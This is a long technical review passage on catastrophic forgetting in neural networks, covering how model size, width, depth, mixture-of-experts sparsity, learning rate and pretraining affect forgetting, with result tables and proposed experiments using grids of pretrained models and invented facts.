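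*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) compared four sizes of Qwen2.5 model and found that larger models forgot more, the opposite of the usual pattern. The study trained LoRA adapters for each model on 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks. The replay text came from an open collection of web pages. The table gives the average drop on six general benchmarks, in points, with the gain on the new task in brackets.

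| Parameters | Score before | No protection | Replay | Replay and weak KL penalty | Replay and stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 (2.3) | 2.2 (2.4) | 1.3 (2.4) | 0.4 (1.2) |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 (2.1) | 4.1 (1.8) | 0.7 (2.5) | −0.7 (1.5) |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 (2.6) | 6.8 (2.6) | 3.7 (2.7) | −0.1 (2.0) |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 (2.9) | 8.5 (2.7) | 5.3 (2.9) | 0.0 (1.3) |

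Without protection against forgetting, the largest model lost more than twice as many points as the smallest and ended below the smallest model's starting score. Some of this difference, but probably not all, arises because the smallest model started closer to the score it would get by guessing and so had fewer points to lose. If guessing would score 20 to 25 points on this mix of tests, the smallest model lost 33% to 40% of its score above chance and the largest lost 43% to 48%. Riemer and colleagues chose one learning rate using the 3-billion-parameter model and applied it to all four models, and that rate may have been too high for the largest.

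Lack of room can't explain these results. A few thousand short examples are a tiny fraction of what even the smallest model can store, and the largest model, which had the most room, forgot the most. With replay and the weak penalty, the models learned as much as before, and forgetting fell by about three-quarters in the largest model and more in the others. The stronger penalty removed nearly all the forgetting at every size, but the models also learned less. Self-generated replay worked less well because the researchers couldn't get the models to write sufficiently varied text.

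The updates in Thede and colleagues' experiments are a harder test because they involve continued pretraining on a whole domain. Before every step, their method scores each candidate passage and trains the model on those with the highest scores. A new passage scores highly if the model could still learn a lot from it, and an old passage scores highly if the model has become worse at predicting it. On legal text, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reached the same loss on the new material as it did with a fixed 10% of replay, but its loss on general text rose by 0.031 nats instead of 0.075. More than half of the forgetting that remained with fixed replay was therefore also avoidable, and lack of room can account for at most the remaining 0.031 nats.

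## Does the kind of size matter: width, depth and sparse experts

Two networks with the same number of parameters can forget very different amounts. In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of image classifier from scratch on 20 tasks in turn. Each task had five categories of small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset. They measured forgetting as the drop from a network's best accuracy on a task to its accuracy after the final task, averaged over all tasks but the last.

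| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on tasks just learned | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 26.9 million | 81.0% | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 67.8% | 9.5 |
| Vision transformer | 30.7 million | 67.4% | 12.2 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 36.7 million | 82.5% | 35.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 million | 72.6% | 39.9 |

The smallest plain convolutional network, with 300,000 parameters, lost 12.6 points, about a third of what the wide ResNet lost with 120 times as many parameters. In these networks, the design affected forgetting more than the parameter count did.

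Some of the low forgetting comes from learning less. On ten larger tasks from ImageNet, a plain network with 24 million parameters forgot 3.9 points and a ResNet-50 of about the same size forgot 19.0. But the ResNet had reached 83.3% on each new task, compared with 70.1% for the plain network, and their final accuracies were within a point of each other. On CIFAR-100, however, the plain network in the table learned nearly as well as the wide ResNet and still forgot far less.

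### Wider or deeper

In an earlier paper, *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), the same group (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues) varied width (the number of units in each layer) and depth separately. They trained simple networks to read handwritten digits, then the same digits rotated by 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees. Widening a two-layer network from 32 to 2,048 units reduced forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points, and the wider networks also learned each task slightly better. On the CIFAR-100 tasks, making a ResNet eight times as wide reduced forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points.

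Extra layers didn't reduce forgetting. At about 3.6 million parameters, a wide ResNet with 10 layers forgot 29.4 points and a narrower one with 28 layers forgot 36.2. Among the digit networks with 256 units per layer, the eight-layer network had more than twice as many parameters as the two-layer one but forgot about as much (32.1 points compared with 31.4).

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that capacity alone can't explain this, because forgetting can differ even between models that can represent exactly the same functions. Suppose a linear model has two weights of 1 and correctly outputs 1 for the old example, (1, 0). The new example is (0, 1), and its correct output is 4. Training raises the second weight to 4 and leaves the first alone, so the model forgets nothing. Suppose a second model multiplies the first model's output by a third weight, which also starts at 1. It can represent exactly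 the same functions. But training it in small steps raises the second and third weights together, to 2 each, which doubles the output for the old example from 1 to 2. The extra layer causes forgetting because both examples use its weight.

The benefit of width also shrinks as networks get wider. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, extended the rotation experiment to a width of 65,536. Increasing the width from 32 to 65,536 reduced forgetting from 37.7 to 26.7 points on digits, but only from 46.0 to 44.6 on pictures of clothing. On photographs of house numbers, greater width made little difference in networks with one hidden layer and increased forgetting in those with two or three.

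They also prove an upper limit on how much the network's outputs on an old task can change, which falls with width $W$ as $W^{-\beta}$. The proof assumes that weights move less from their starting values during training in wider networks, which they checked by measurement. The measurements gave a $\beta$ of about 0.31 for digits and 0.12 for clothing, so halving the limit would take about 9 times the width for digits and over 300 times for clothing. Actual forgetting fell even more slowly. Over the whole range of widths, the limit for digits drops by about 90%, while forgetting dropped by 29%.

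Restricting each task to a random tenth of the units did far more. At a width of 16,384, it reduced forgetting on digits from 27.9 points to 0.2. Any two tasks then share only about a tenth of the units that each one uses. The network has no more parameters than before, and each task has less room, so the likeliest explanation is that the tasks interfere less. (The method does require the network to know which task each image belongs to.)

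*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), however, found that forgetting barely depended on width in three families of image network. Those networks were trained for 30 passes through the data for each task, while the digit and CIFAR-100 networks in the 2021 study were trained for five. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) also reports that wide networks lost their advantage when trained to high accuracy.

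### Lazy networks and networks that learn features

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. In lazy training, a network's features (the values of its internal units) barely change, and it learns through many tiny adjustments. In the feature-learning regime, also called rich training, the features change substantially.

Ordinary networks become lazier as they get wider. Suppose $N$ units feed into an output, each through a weight of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is roughly how standard starting values are set. To raise the output by 1, each unit has to move by only $1/\sqrt{N}$, because

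$$N \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} = 1.$$

Each unit moves by 0.125 when there are 64 units and by 0.016 when there are 4,096. A study that simply widens a network therefore also makes its features move less, and either change could reduce forgetting.

To separate them, Graldi and colleagues scaled their networks in two ways. The neural tangent parameterization behaves like the ordinary set-up. The maximal update parameterization, or µP, shrinks the output further as the network gets wider and raises the learning rate to compensate. Under µP, each unit in the example would have to move by 0.125 at every width. The two versions are identical at a width of 64.

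The researchers trained six-layer ResNets from scratch on five tasks in turn, each requiring the network to tell apart two categories of CIFAR-10 images. They measured forgetting as a share of the accuracy reached on each task, so that networks that learned more wouldn't automatically appear to forget more. Wider networks forgot less in the ordinary set-up, but not in µP. A mathematical description of an infinitely wide two-layer network gave the same contrast on a tiny set of digit images.

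They then varied the amount of feature learning directly, with a setting $\gamma_0$ that ranges from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Forgetting stayed low up to a $\gamma_0$ of roughly 0.1 and then rose sharply. Extra width reduced forgetting only below this threshold. But the laziest networks also learned new tasks poorly, and average accuracy over all five tasks was highest at a $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1 for every width. Forgetting may have risen so sharply partly because the learning rate increased with the square of $\gamma_0$ and may have been too high at the upper end.

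This would explain why width helped less when Graldi and colleagues lengthened training in the ordinary set-up. Longer training gives features more time to change, so even an ordinary wide network stops being lazy. In their experiments, features did change more, and forgetting increased.

### What this means for the capacity-volume intuition

A network 4,096 units wide has about 4,096 times as many hidden-layer weights as one 64 units wide. If extra capacity alone protected old knowledge, the wider network should have forgotten far less in both set-ups. The linear regression theorem that supports the capacity view describes an entirely lazy model, because the model's features never change.

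Someone who holds the capacity view could reply that none of these networks was full, since the labels of all five tasks contain at most 50,000 bits. This is a fair defence of the claim that a full model has to forget, but not of the broader claim that a model with more spare room will forget less in an ordinary update.

Width did reduce forgetting in feature-learning networks if the first task prepared them for the later ones. Graldi and colleagues divided images from TinyImageNet into five tasks of either 2 or 40 categories each. Width didn't reduce forgetting with 2 categories per task, but it did with 40, even at the highest level of feature learning. With 40, the first task had apparently taught the network features that suited the other tasks, so those features hardly changed afterwards. The researchers call this a pretraining effect and link it to Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that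 size protects pretrained networks but not networks trained from scratch.

Width may therefore help a pretrained language model more when an update resembles its earlier training than when the update forces it to change its features. This is still a conjecture, because the experiments used only image networks trained from scratch with plain gradient descent.

### Does depth make forgetting worse?

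In the 2021 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, deeper networks generally forgot more. By the fifth rotation task, the first-layer gradient was almost three times as large in an eight-layer network as in a two-layer one, so new tasks changed the early layers more. Guha and Lakshman found that increasing depth from one to three layers increased forgetting on images of clothing and traffic signs but made no clear difference on digits or house numbers. Networks with more than three layers usually forgot less, but only because they didn't learn the tasks as well.

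This may be another effect of feature learning. In the ordinary set-up, extra layers make features change more. When Graldi and colleagues compensated by dividing each layer's contribution by the square root of the number of layers, forgetting stayed about the same at every depth. This evidence, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that depth itself neither helps nor hurts. It fits with the pretrained ResNets of Ramasesh and colleagues, which forgot less as they got larger even though they grew only in depth.

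*The Impact of Model Size on Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (Lee, 2024) tested a harder setting, in which each batch of data arrives once and the network is never told which task an image belongs to. The networks learned the ten categories of CIFAR-10 two at a time, with a replay memory of 500 images. Final accuracy fell as the networks got larger, from 37.1% for ResNet-18 to 35.7% for ResNet-34 and 30.4% for ResNet-50. A narrower version of ResNet-18 did best, with 53.6%.

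These scores reflect slow learning as well as forgetting. ResNet-50 forgot the most when the data arrived only once but the least when the networks could go over each task's data repeatedly. All the networks started with the same learning rate, which may not have suited every size. Besides being deeper than ResNet-34, ResNet-50 is about four times as wide in places and uses a different kind of block, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of depth.

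### Models that use only some of their parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes every parameter in the model, while the active count includes only those used for one token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If capacity protects old knowledge, the total count should matter. A sparse model may also forget less because its updates interfere less with old knowledge, since training on a token changes only the experts that process it and the parameters that all tokens share.

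Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) make the clearest comparison in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*. They chose a mixture-of-experts model with 500 million active parameters and a dense model with 1 billion because the two had similar pretraining losses. Judging by its dimensions, the sparse model stores roughly 2 billion parameters in total. They updated both models on 500 million tokens each of books, mathematics, code and German. The models improved on the new text by almost the same amount, but the loss on pretraining text rose 21% more in the dense model. With 25% replay, forgetting fell by about 70% in both models, and the gap narrowed to 13%.

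The sparse model forgot 17% less than the dense one despite having fewer active parameters, so the active count predicts the wrong direction. The total count predicts the right direction but probably exaggerates the difference. If forgetting depended on size as steeply as in Bethune and colleagues' arXiv runs, the sparse model would have forgotten about 67% more than the dense one based on active parameters, and about 40% less based on total parameters.

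The two models differed in other ways too. Chu and colleagues pretrained each on 50 tokens per active parameter, so they trained the dense model on twice as much text and about four times as many tokens per stored parameter. During the update, they also froze the sparse model's routers but left the whole dense model trainable.

Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, matched the models by active parameters instead. They used a dense model with 570 million parameters and four sparse ones with about 500 million active and 2 billion in total. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens of English, then on another 200 billion that included German or code. They compared these models with ones trained on all the data together from the start.

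| Second stage | Model | English benchmarks after the update | English benchmarks after full retraining | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, 40% replay | Dense | 48.2 | 48.4 | 0.3 |
| German, 40% replay | Sparse | 53.6 | 53.9 | 0.3 |
| Code, 30% replay | Dense | 49.2 | 49.6 | 0.4 |
| Code, 30% replay | Sparse | 53.7 | 54.8 | 1.1 |

The sparse model performed better throughout, but its extra stored parameters didn't bring it closer to full retraining. With so much replay, there was little forgetting left for them to prevent.

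It is also unclear how much damage comes from the routers, which may start sending old kinds of text to the wrong experts. Thérien and colleagues found the routers surprisingly robust, even without replay. *LEGO*, however, attributes catastrophic forgetting in these models to new training that overwrites the routers. *SAME* (2026) tested the effect of router changes alone in a model that learned tasks with images and text. It froze the experts and the internal representations of the first task, and found that changes to the router lowered accuracy on that task modestly, by up to 2.1%.

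The shared parts of a sparse model may also cause forgetting. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, all tokens use the same attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) attributes some forgetting to these layers, and Chu and colleagues prove that sharing them causes forgetting in a simplified linear model. But when they gave different tokens different attention layers in a real language model, forgetting fell by only 3% without replay and 5% with it.

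### What changes together in an ordinary family

Developers usually increase width and depth together when they build larger models in a family. The four dense models that Chu and colleagues trained range from 480 to 1,280 units wide and from 12 to 32 layers deep, with 40 units of width per layer in each. If width reduces forgetting and depth increases it, a comparison within such a family shows only the net effect, however many sizes it includes. The output embeddings, the table used to turn the model's internal state into token probabilities, also make up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models.

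The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because it affects whether a wide language model is lazy. The argument that ordinary networks become lazier with width applies to plain gradient descent. With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step. If a unit has $N$ inputs and all the weight changes shift its value in the same direction, that value moves by about $\eta N$. At a fixed learning rate, features would therefore change more in a wider model. To keep feature learning constant, the rate has to be inversely proportional to width.

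In Bethune and colleagues' experiment, the largest model was four times as wide as the smallest and was updated at about three-tenths of the learning rate. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate that its features moved about 1.2 times as far per step, so lazy training probably doesn't explain why it forgot less. Riemer and colleagues used the same learning rate at every size, so greater feature movement in the wider models could help explain why their largest model forgot the most without replay.

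## Experiments that can separate size from its confounders

Two models trained on the same new text can still differ in learning rate, pretraining and the amount of new text relative to their size. Han and colleagues trained five Pythia models on the same 40 million tokens of Korean, without replay, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. Forgetting fell from 1.45 nats in the smallest model to 0.10 in the largest. The table also includes OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family.

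| Model | New tokens per parameter | Learning rate of the update | Forgetting (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.247 | 0.00003 | 1.45 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0.47 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.0058 | 0.00003 | 0.11 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.0034 | 0.00003 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.027 | 0.0003 | 1.14 |

Han and colleagues argue that the largest models forgot little because the update was small for them, and that size itself did not protect them.

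### Forgetting in the words the new text lacks

Their argument rests on a mechanism that has little to do with room. For every token in its vocabulary, a model has a list of numbers called an output embedding. It scores a token by multiplying this list with its internal state $h$, then turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient for the embedding of token $t$ is

$$(p_t - 1)\,h \ \text{ if } t \text{ is the right token, and } \ p_t\,h \ \text{ if it is not,}$$

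where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave it. An English word that never occurs in the Korean text is never the right token. Every step therefore pushes its embedding the same way, towards a lower score.

The push is tiny, because the model already gives English words very low probabilities in Korean text. But the Adam optimizer divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so for a steady gradient of size $g$ the step is roughly

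$$\eta \times \frac{g}{g + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸, typical for an output embedding, still produces 83% of a full step. Raising $\epsilon$ to 10⁻⁴ cuts that to 0.05%. For a gradient of 10⁻⁵, typical of the rest of the network, the same change leaves 9%. Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ for the output embeddings alone, and this is the change to the optimizer that removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven models.

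They also froze groups of parameters to see which ones caused the forgetting. Freezing the output-embedding parameters with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five models and didn't reduce learning. Freezing the same number of parameters in the body of the network reduced forgetting by at most 12%.

Another confounder is the share of parameters in the output embeddings, which is 24% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 7% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Forgetting concentrated in these embeddings could therefore shrink with size even if extra capacity made no difference.

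### Do the largest models forget more when they get more text?

Han and colleagues extended the update to 160 million tokens for the two largest models. Forgetting in the 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.24 nats after 40 million tokens to 0.31 after 80 million, then stayed there. In the 12-billion-parameter model, which trained at a lower learning rate this time, it rose from 0.04 to 0.08 and also levelled off. The learning rate fell during the runs, which may be why forgetting stopped rising.

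The learning-rate schedule alone had a large effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had forgotten 0.24 nats after 40 million tokens of the long run, but 0.11 nats in a separate run that ended at 40 million tokens and had the same peak learning rate. At that point, only the short run had finished lowering its learning rate.

The extension allows a rough test of the underfeeding claim, that larger models forget less because they receive fewer new tokens per parameter. With 160 million tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model received 0.023 new tokens per parameter, close to the 0.028 that the 1.4-billion-parameter model received in the original experiment. If this ratio determined forgetting, the two models should have forgotten similar amounts. But the larger model forgot 0.305 nats and the smaller one 0.473, so size itself still seems to reduce forgetting.

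But the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained at 3.3 times the learning rate of the larger one. The same increase raised forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B from 0.137 to 0.629 nats, while learning rose by only 18%. Han and colleagues report that one of the Pythia models, trained on Korean, learned 0.6% more at the higher rate but forgot about four times as much. If the 1.4-billion-parameter model responded like that, it would have forgotten only about 0.12 nats at the lower rate, less than the larger model did. The comparison therefore can't show whether greater size reduces forgetting, increases it or has no effect.

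OLMo-2-1B and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model are almost the same size and received almost the same number of new tokens per parameter. OLMo still forgot 2.4 times as much. Neither size nor the token ratio can explain that difference, but the learning rate probably can, since OLMo's was three times as high. In another experiment, OLMo trained at Pythia's rate on 60 million tokens and forgot 0.40 nats, slightly less than Pythia had on 40 million. If overtraining were the main cause of forgetting, OLMo should have forgotten more in that experiment, because it had seen about 13 times as much pretraining text. This is only weak evidence against overtraining, though, because the models differ in many other ways.

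Using one learning rate for every model doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on the rate chosen. At 0.00001, the smallest Pythia model forgot 0.49 nats and the two largest forgot less than 0.025, but TinyLlama, a model from another family with only 1.1 billion parameters, also forgot less than 0.025. At 0.0003, the ranking reversed, with the smallest Pythia model forgetting 3.1 nats and the largest 6.0. The largest also got worse at Korean.

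### Fixed updates and scaled updates

If a developer wants to add 40 million tokens of Korean, training each candidate model on the same text shows which one forgets least. But it doesn't show whether larger models forget less because the text fills a smaller share of their capacity. To test that, the amount of new text has to increase with model size.

Suppose forgetting depends only on the ratio of new text to model size, as in the simplest capacity view, and grows with the square root of that ratio. A model ten times larger then forgets 32% as much as the smaller one when both are trained on the same amount of new text, and the same amount when its text also grows tenfold. Even in the second case, a developer can gain from the larger model, because it can be trained on ten times as much new text without forgetting more.

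The two comparisons can give different answers in practice. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) measured how much early training on one kind of data harms later learning of another, which is the reverse of forgetting. In small image networks that all trained on the same data, the harm nearly vanished as the networks got wider. Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text. At all three sizes, models that began with code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a clearly higher loss on English than models that began with English. The experiments also used different kinds of data and network, so scaling the data may not be the only reason the results differ.

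An experimenter can keep the extra text from adding training steps by fixing the number of steps and the batch size. The small model then trains on a short text many times, while the large model trains on a long text fewer times. Bethune and colleagues did this when they ran every update for 12,000 steps.

### Comparing models at the same level of learning

Kalajdzievski's 2024 paper, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, gives an early reason to compare models at equal loss on the new task. It used one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and trained LoRA adapters of six sizes on either instructions or recent news. It measured forgetting by how badly the updated model predicted the original model's choices on Wikipedia text. Forgetting grew as a power law in both the number of steps and the number of parameters trained. But a linear function of the new-task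 loss explained 95% of the variation in forgetting for instructions and 97% for news. Each further 0.1 nats of improvement on the new data came with about 0.17 nats of forgetting for instructions and 0.11 for news.

Kalajdzievski inferred that larger models had forgotten more in earlier work because they had learned the new data better. The experiment couldn't test this because it varied the number of parameters trained within a single model, not the size of the model. The straight line also didn't hold for some other training methods. It explained just 19% of the variation when Kalajdzievski added several kinds of runs, including ones that trained only the top three layers or only about a million parameters. Equal new-task loss is therefore a necessary control, but models with the same loss can still differ in how they reached it.

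### A grid that varies one thing at a time

Marek and colleagues have come closest to separating these factors. They varied model size and pretraining text independently, stopped updates at equal loss on the new task, and ran them with and without replay. However, they varied the learning rate only in 6-million-parameter models and didn't vary the amount of new text along with size.

A fuller design could use three model sizes and four amounts of pretraining, with each amount five times the previous one. The entries in this table are numbers of pretraining tokens.

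| Pretraining tokens per parameter | 40 million parameters | 200 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 billion | 4 billion | 20 billion |
| 100 | 4 billion | 20 billion | 100 billion |
| 500 | 20 billion | 100 billion | 500 billion |
| 2,500 | 100 billion | 500 billion | 2.5 trillion |

Each row holds tokens per parameter constant. The diagonals hold the total text constant. On one diagonal, for example, models of all three sizes train on 20 billion tokens. Some pairs match in compute, such as the 40-million-parameter model with 20 billion tokens and the 200-million-parameter model with 4 billion. Comparing models at equal pretraining loss would require interpolating between the entries.

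Every model would then train on 4, 20, 100 and 500 million tokens of new text, at five or more learning rates, with and without replay. Each amount is five times the previous one, as with the model sizes, so the same runs can compare models given equal amounts of new text and models given new text in proportion to their size. For example, at 0.1 new tokens per parameter, the three sizes would train on 4, 20 and 100 million tokens. The experimenter would plot the forgetting frontier for each model and read off the old loss at several levels of new loss.

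The search over learning rates has to be equally thorough at every model size. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested between two and nine rates per model, with fewer for the larger models because those runs cost more. A coarser search is less likely to find the best trade-off, so it biases a comparison of sizes against the large models.

The experimenter could vary sharpness separately by pretraining second copies of the models at the two smaller sizes with a higher peak learning rate or with sharpness-aware minimization. Widening the networks so that feature learning stays constant, as Graldi and colleagues did, would remove another difference between the sizes.

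Pretraining the grid would take about 2 × 10²² operations. At 400 trillion useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for an Nvidia H100 chip, that is about 13,500 GPU-hours, or nine days on 64 chips. The largest model's longest pretraining run accounts for over three-quarters of this, and leaving it out would reduce the total to about 3,100 GPU-hours. The updates would add perhaps a tenth. This is expensive for a university group but a small expense for a company that trains large models.

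Researchers can also control for pretraining, with less compute, by training models from scratch. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), the researchers did this with robot-control models of several sizes, which they trained on a series of tasks. On their measure, positive values mean forgetting. When they kept an 80-million-parameter image component and enlarged the rest of the model from 17 million to 250 million parameters, the value fell from 0.063 to −0.048. Pretraining can't explain that difference. The result conflicts with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that larger image networks trained from scratch forgot no less than smaller ones, and one preliminary experiment isn't enough to explain the conflict.

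### What each view predicts

The next table shows what each explanation predicts for the gap in forgetting between a small model and a large one. Both models receive the same update in every row except the last. All the comparisons with an update assume equal loss on the new data.

| Comparison | More room | Less interference | Pretraining | Learning rate and sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pretraining loss | Large model forgets less, as the small one is nearer full | Large model forgets less | Large model forgets less, as the small one is more overtrained | Large model forgets less if it is flatter |
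| Equal pretraining tokens per parameter | Gap only if the small model runs out of room | Gap remains | Gap due to overtraining goes, gap due to better features stays | Gap only if sharpness still differs |
| Equal sharpness | Gap remains if the small model is full | Gap remains, unless sharpness is measured along the update | Gap shrinks | No gap if both move equally far |
| Replay off | No necessary gap until the small model is full | Large gap | Gap follows the amount of pretraining | Gap follows sharpness and distance |
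| Replay on | Gap remains if the small model is full | Gap mostly disappears | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks |
| Random noise, no new data | No gap, unless full models are more fragile | No gap | Overtrained model suffers more | Sharper model suffers more, whatever its size |
| New data scaled with size | Gap disappears | Gap shrinks and may reverse | Gap remains | Gap remains if the number of steps is equal |

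The view that size gives no general protection predicts no consistent gap in any row.

The first row is the same in all four columns, so the matched-loss result of Marek and colleagues can't decide between them. The row with replay is much better at separating room from interference.

In the noise test, adding the same amount of noise to each parameter moves a model with 25 times as many parameters five times as far in total. A larger model could look fragile for that reason alone, so the experimenter should report the damage both for equal noise per parameter and for equal total distance.

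Under the interference view, the result in the last row could reverse because width grows more slowly than the number of parameters. If width and depth increase together, a model with ten times the parameters is only about 2.2 times as wide. Ten times the text could bring close to ten times as many new features, which would be more crowded in the larger model. Ordinary text repeats itself, so the increase in new features would probably be smaller.

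### A test with facts of known size

The capacity view's prediction is most precise when the experimenter knows exactly how many bits the model holds and how many the update adds. This is possible with invented facts but not with ordinary text. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) points out that using invented facts also prevents the new data from accidentally containing the old knowledge and guarantees that replay text contains it.

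Suppose a model can hold $C$ bits, already holds $a$ bits of old facts, and gains $b$ bits of new ones. If the two sets are independent, the total can't exceed the capacity, so

$$\text{necessary loss of old bits} = \max(0,\; a + b - C).$$

The loss is zero until the model is full. After that, it loses one old bit for each new bit. Morris and colleagues prove the underlying limit, that the bits a model stores about separate examples can't add up to more than the information in its parameters. (That strict limit is 16 bits per parameter if each parameter takes up 16 bits of memory. The practical capacity of 2 to 4 bits is only what training has achieved, so a model that seems full might squeeze in a little more.)

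Larger models usually have more unused capacity, but this design can vary size and unused capacity separately. The amounts in the table are in millions of bits and are based on a capacity of 2 bits per parameter.

| Model | Capacity | Old facts | Free room | Necessary loss after gaining 4 | Necessary loss after gaining 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million parameters, half full | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
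| 20 million parameters, seven-eighths full | 40 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 million parameters, half full | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If capacity alone explains forgetting, the first two models should lose the same number of bits even though one is four times larger, and the last two, which are the same size, should behave differently. If the larger model in the second row lost fewer old facts than the small one, something besides free capacity must be protecting it. And if any model lost old facts well before it was full, or lost several bits for each bit it gained, lack of capacity couldn't be the reason.

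The experimenter would first have to measure $C$ for each network instead of assuming a figure. In tests by Morris and colleagues, capacity ranged from 2.9 to 4.2 bits per parameter, depending on the shape of the network and the precision of its parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* needed 96 training runs to measure the capacity of one family of small models.

It is better to count stored bits using the probability the model gives to the right answer, because this registers partial forgetting that a pass mark would either miss or exaggerate. In *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026), each invented person has six attributes worth 33.39 bits in total, and a fact counts as recalled only if the model gives the exact answer in at least four of five versions of the biography, which present the facts in different orders. A birth month then contributes either $\log_2 12 \approx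 3.58$ bits or nothing. If the model instead gets credit for the probability it gives to the right month, and that probability is one half, identifying the month would take 1 more bit, so the model has stored 2.58 of the 3.58 bits.

### Separating lost bits from lost access

A model can also fail to produce facts it still holds, which would look like a loss of bits on either measure. Palit and colleagues also saw their transformer's temporary collapse in a simple memory network they built. Even at the lowest point, that network usually ranked the right answer first among the pool of answers used for the old facts. The new facts in the test should draw on the same pool as the old ones to avoid such a collapse.

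To check whether the model still stores old facts that it fails to recall, the experimenter could briefly retrain it on a tenth of them and test it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, relearning the first group would not help the model work out the second. Any recovery in the second group would therefore come from information that was still in the parameters.

The test should also compare models once they have learned the new facts, because a model can forget old facts before it learns new ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that training on new invented people sharply reduced recall of the old ones within a few hundred steps, when the model had learned almost nothing about the new people. A measurement at that point would show many bits lost for each bit gained. More new people made the drop worse, and replay didn't prevent it, although it helped the model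 recover afterwards.

The last control is joint training, in which a fresh model would learn each combination of old and new facts together. If it can hold them all, a model of the same size that learns them in sequence and forgets some had enough capacity to keep them. The difference between joint and sequential learning can be large. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a method that writes facts directly into a model's weights can add 10,000 facts to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J at once. When the method adds them one after another, the model starts to forget catastrophically after about 1,400.

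### What researchers have already run, and what the rest would cost

No published study appears to have run the whole test. Tan and colleagues filled a pretrained model with random sequences, but counted only the new bits. O'Neill and colleagues measured what happened to old facts, but used only twenty facts, far below capacity. They also note that repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may partly explain the difference in forgetting between the two.

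The nearest attempt is *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compress a model by rounding its parameters, then write new facts only into the gaps between the rounded values, so that rounding again restores the original file. A model trained on 3,000 facts together recalled 61% of them. When it learned them in sequence, it recalled about a fifth as many, and replay raised this to about half. At roughly 22 bits per fact, the facts take up about 65,000 bits, while a 1-billion-parameter model can store at least 2 billion. The gaps hold less than that, but the researchers estimate that facts on this scale used about 1% of the space in them. They conclude that training, not capacity, was the limit. The experiment stored too few facts to reach the point where the capacity view predicts that some must be lost.

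Training a small model until its storage is full is feasible. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), a small model needed 17 billion training tokens to store the biographies of 100,000 invented people, or about 170,000 tokens per person. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) estimates that such a biography contains about 47.6 bits of information. At 2 bits per parameter, a 20-million-parameter model could store about 840,000 biographies, so filling it would take about 143 billion tokens and 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. This would take two days on one chip at 100 trillion operations per second, a cautious estimate for such a small network. A 5-million-parameter model would take three hours.

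Suppose the experimenter starts models of each size at 50%, 75%, 87.5% or 100% of capacity, adds new facts worth an eighth, a quarter, a half or all of that model's capacity, and repeats everything three times. Testing ordinary updates, updates with replay and joint training would take about 310 runs and 7,000 GPU-hours. This estimate assumes 350 exposures per fact, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 to reach 2 bits per parameter, so the GPU-hours could triple.

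A clear result would still apply only to arbitrary facts. A language model that has filled its capacity with real text might lose details of particular passages when it stores an update, and tests of forgetting don't usually measure that loss. We would need the grid of pretrained models to test whether the same limit matters for ordinary text.
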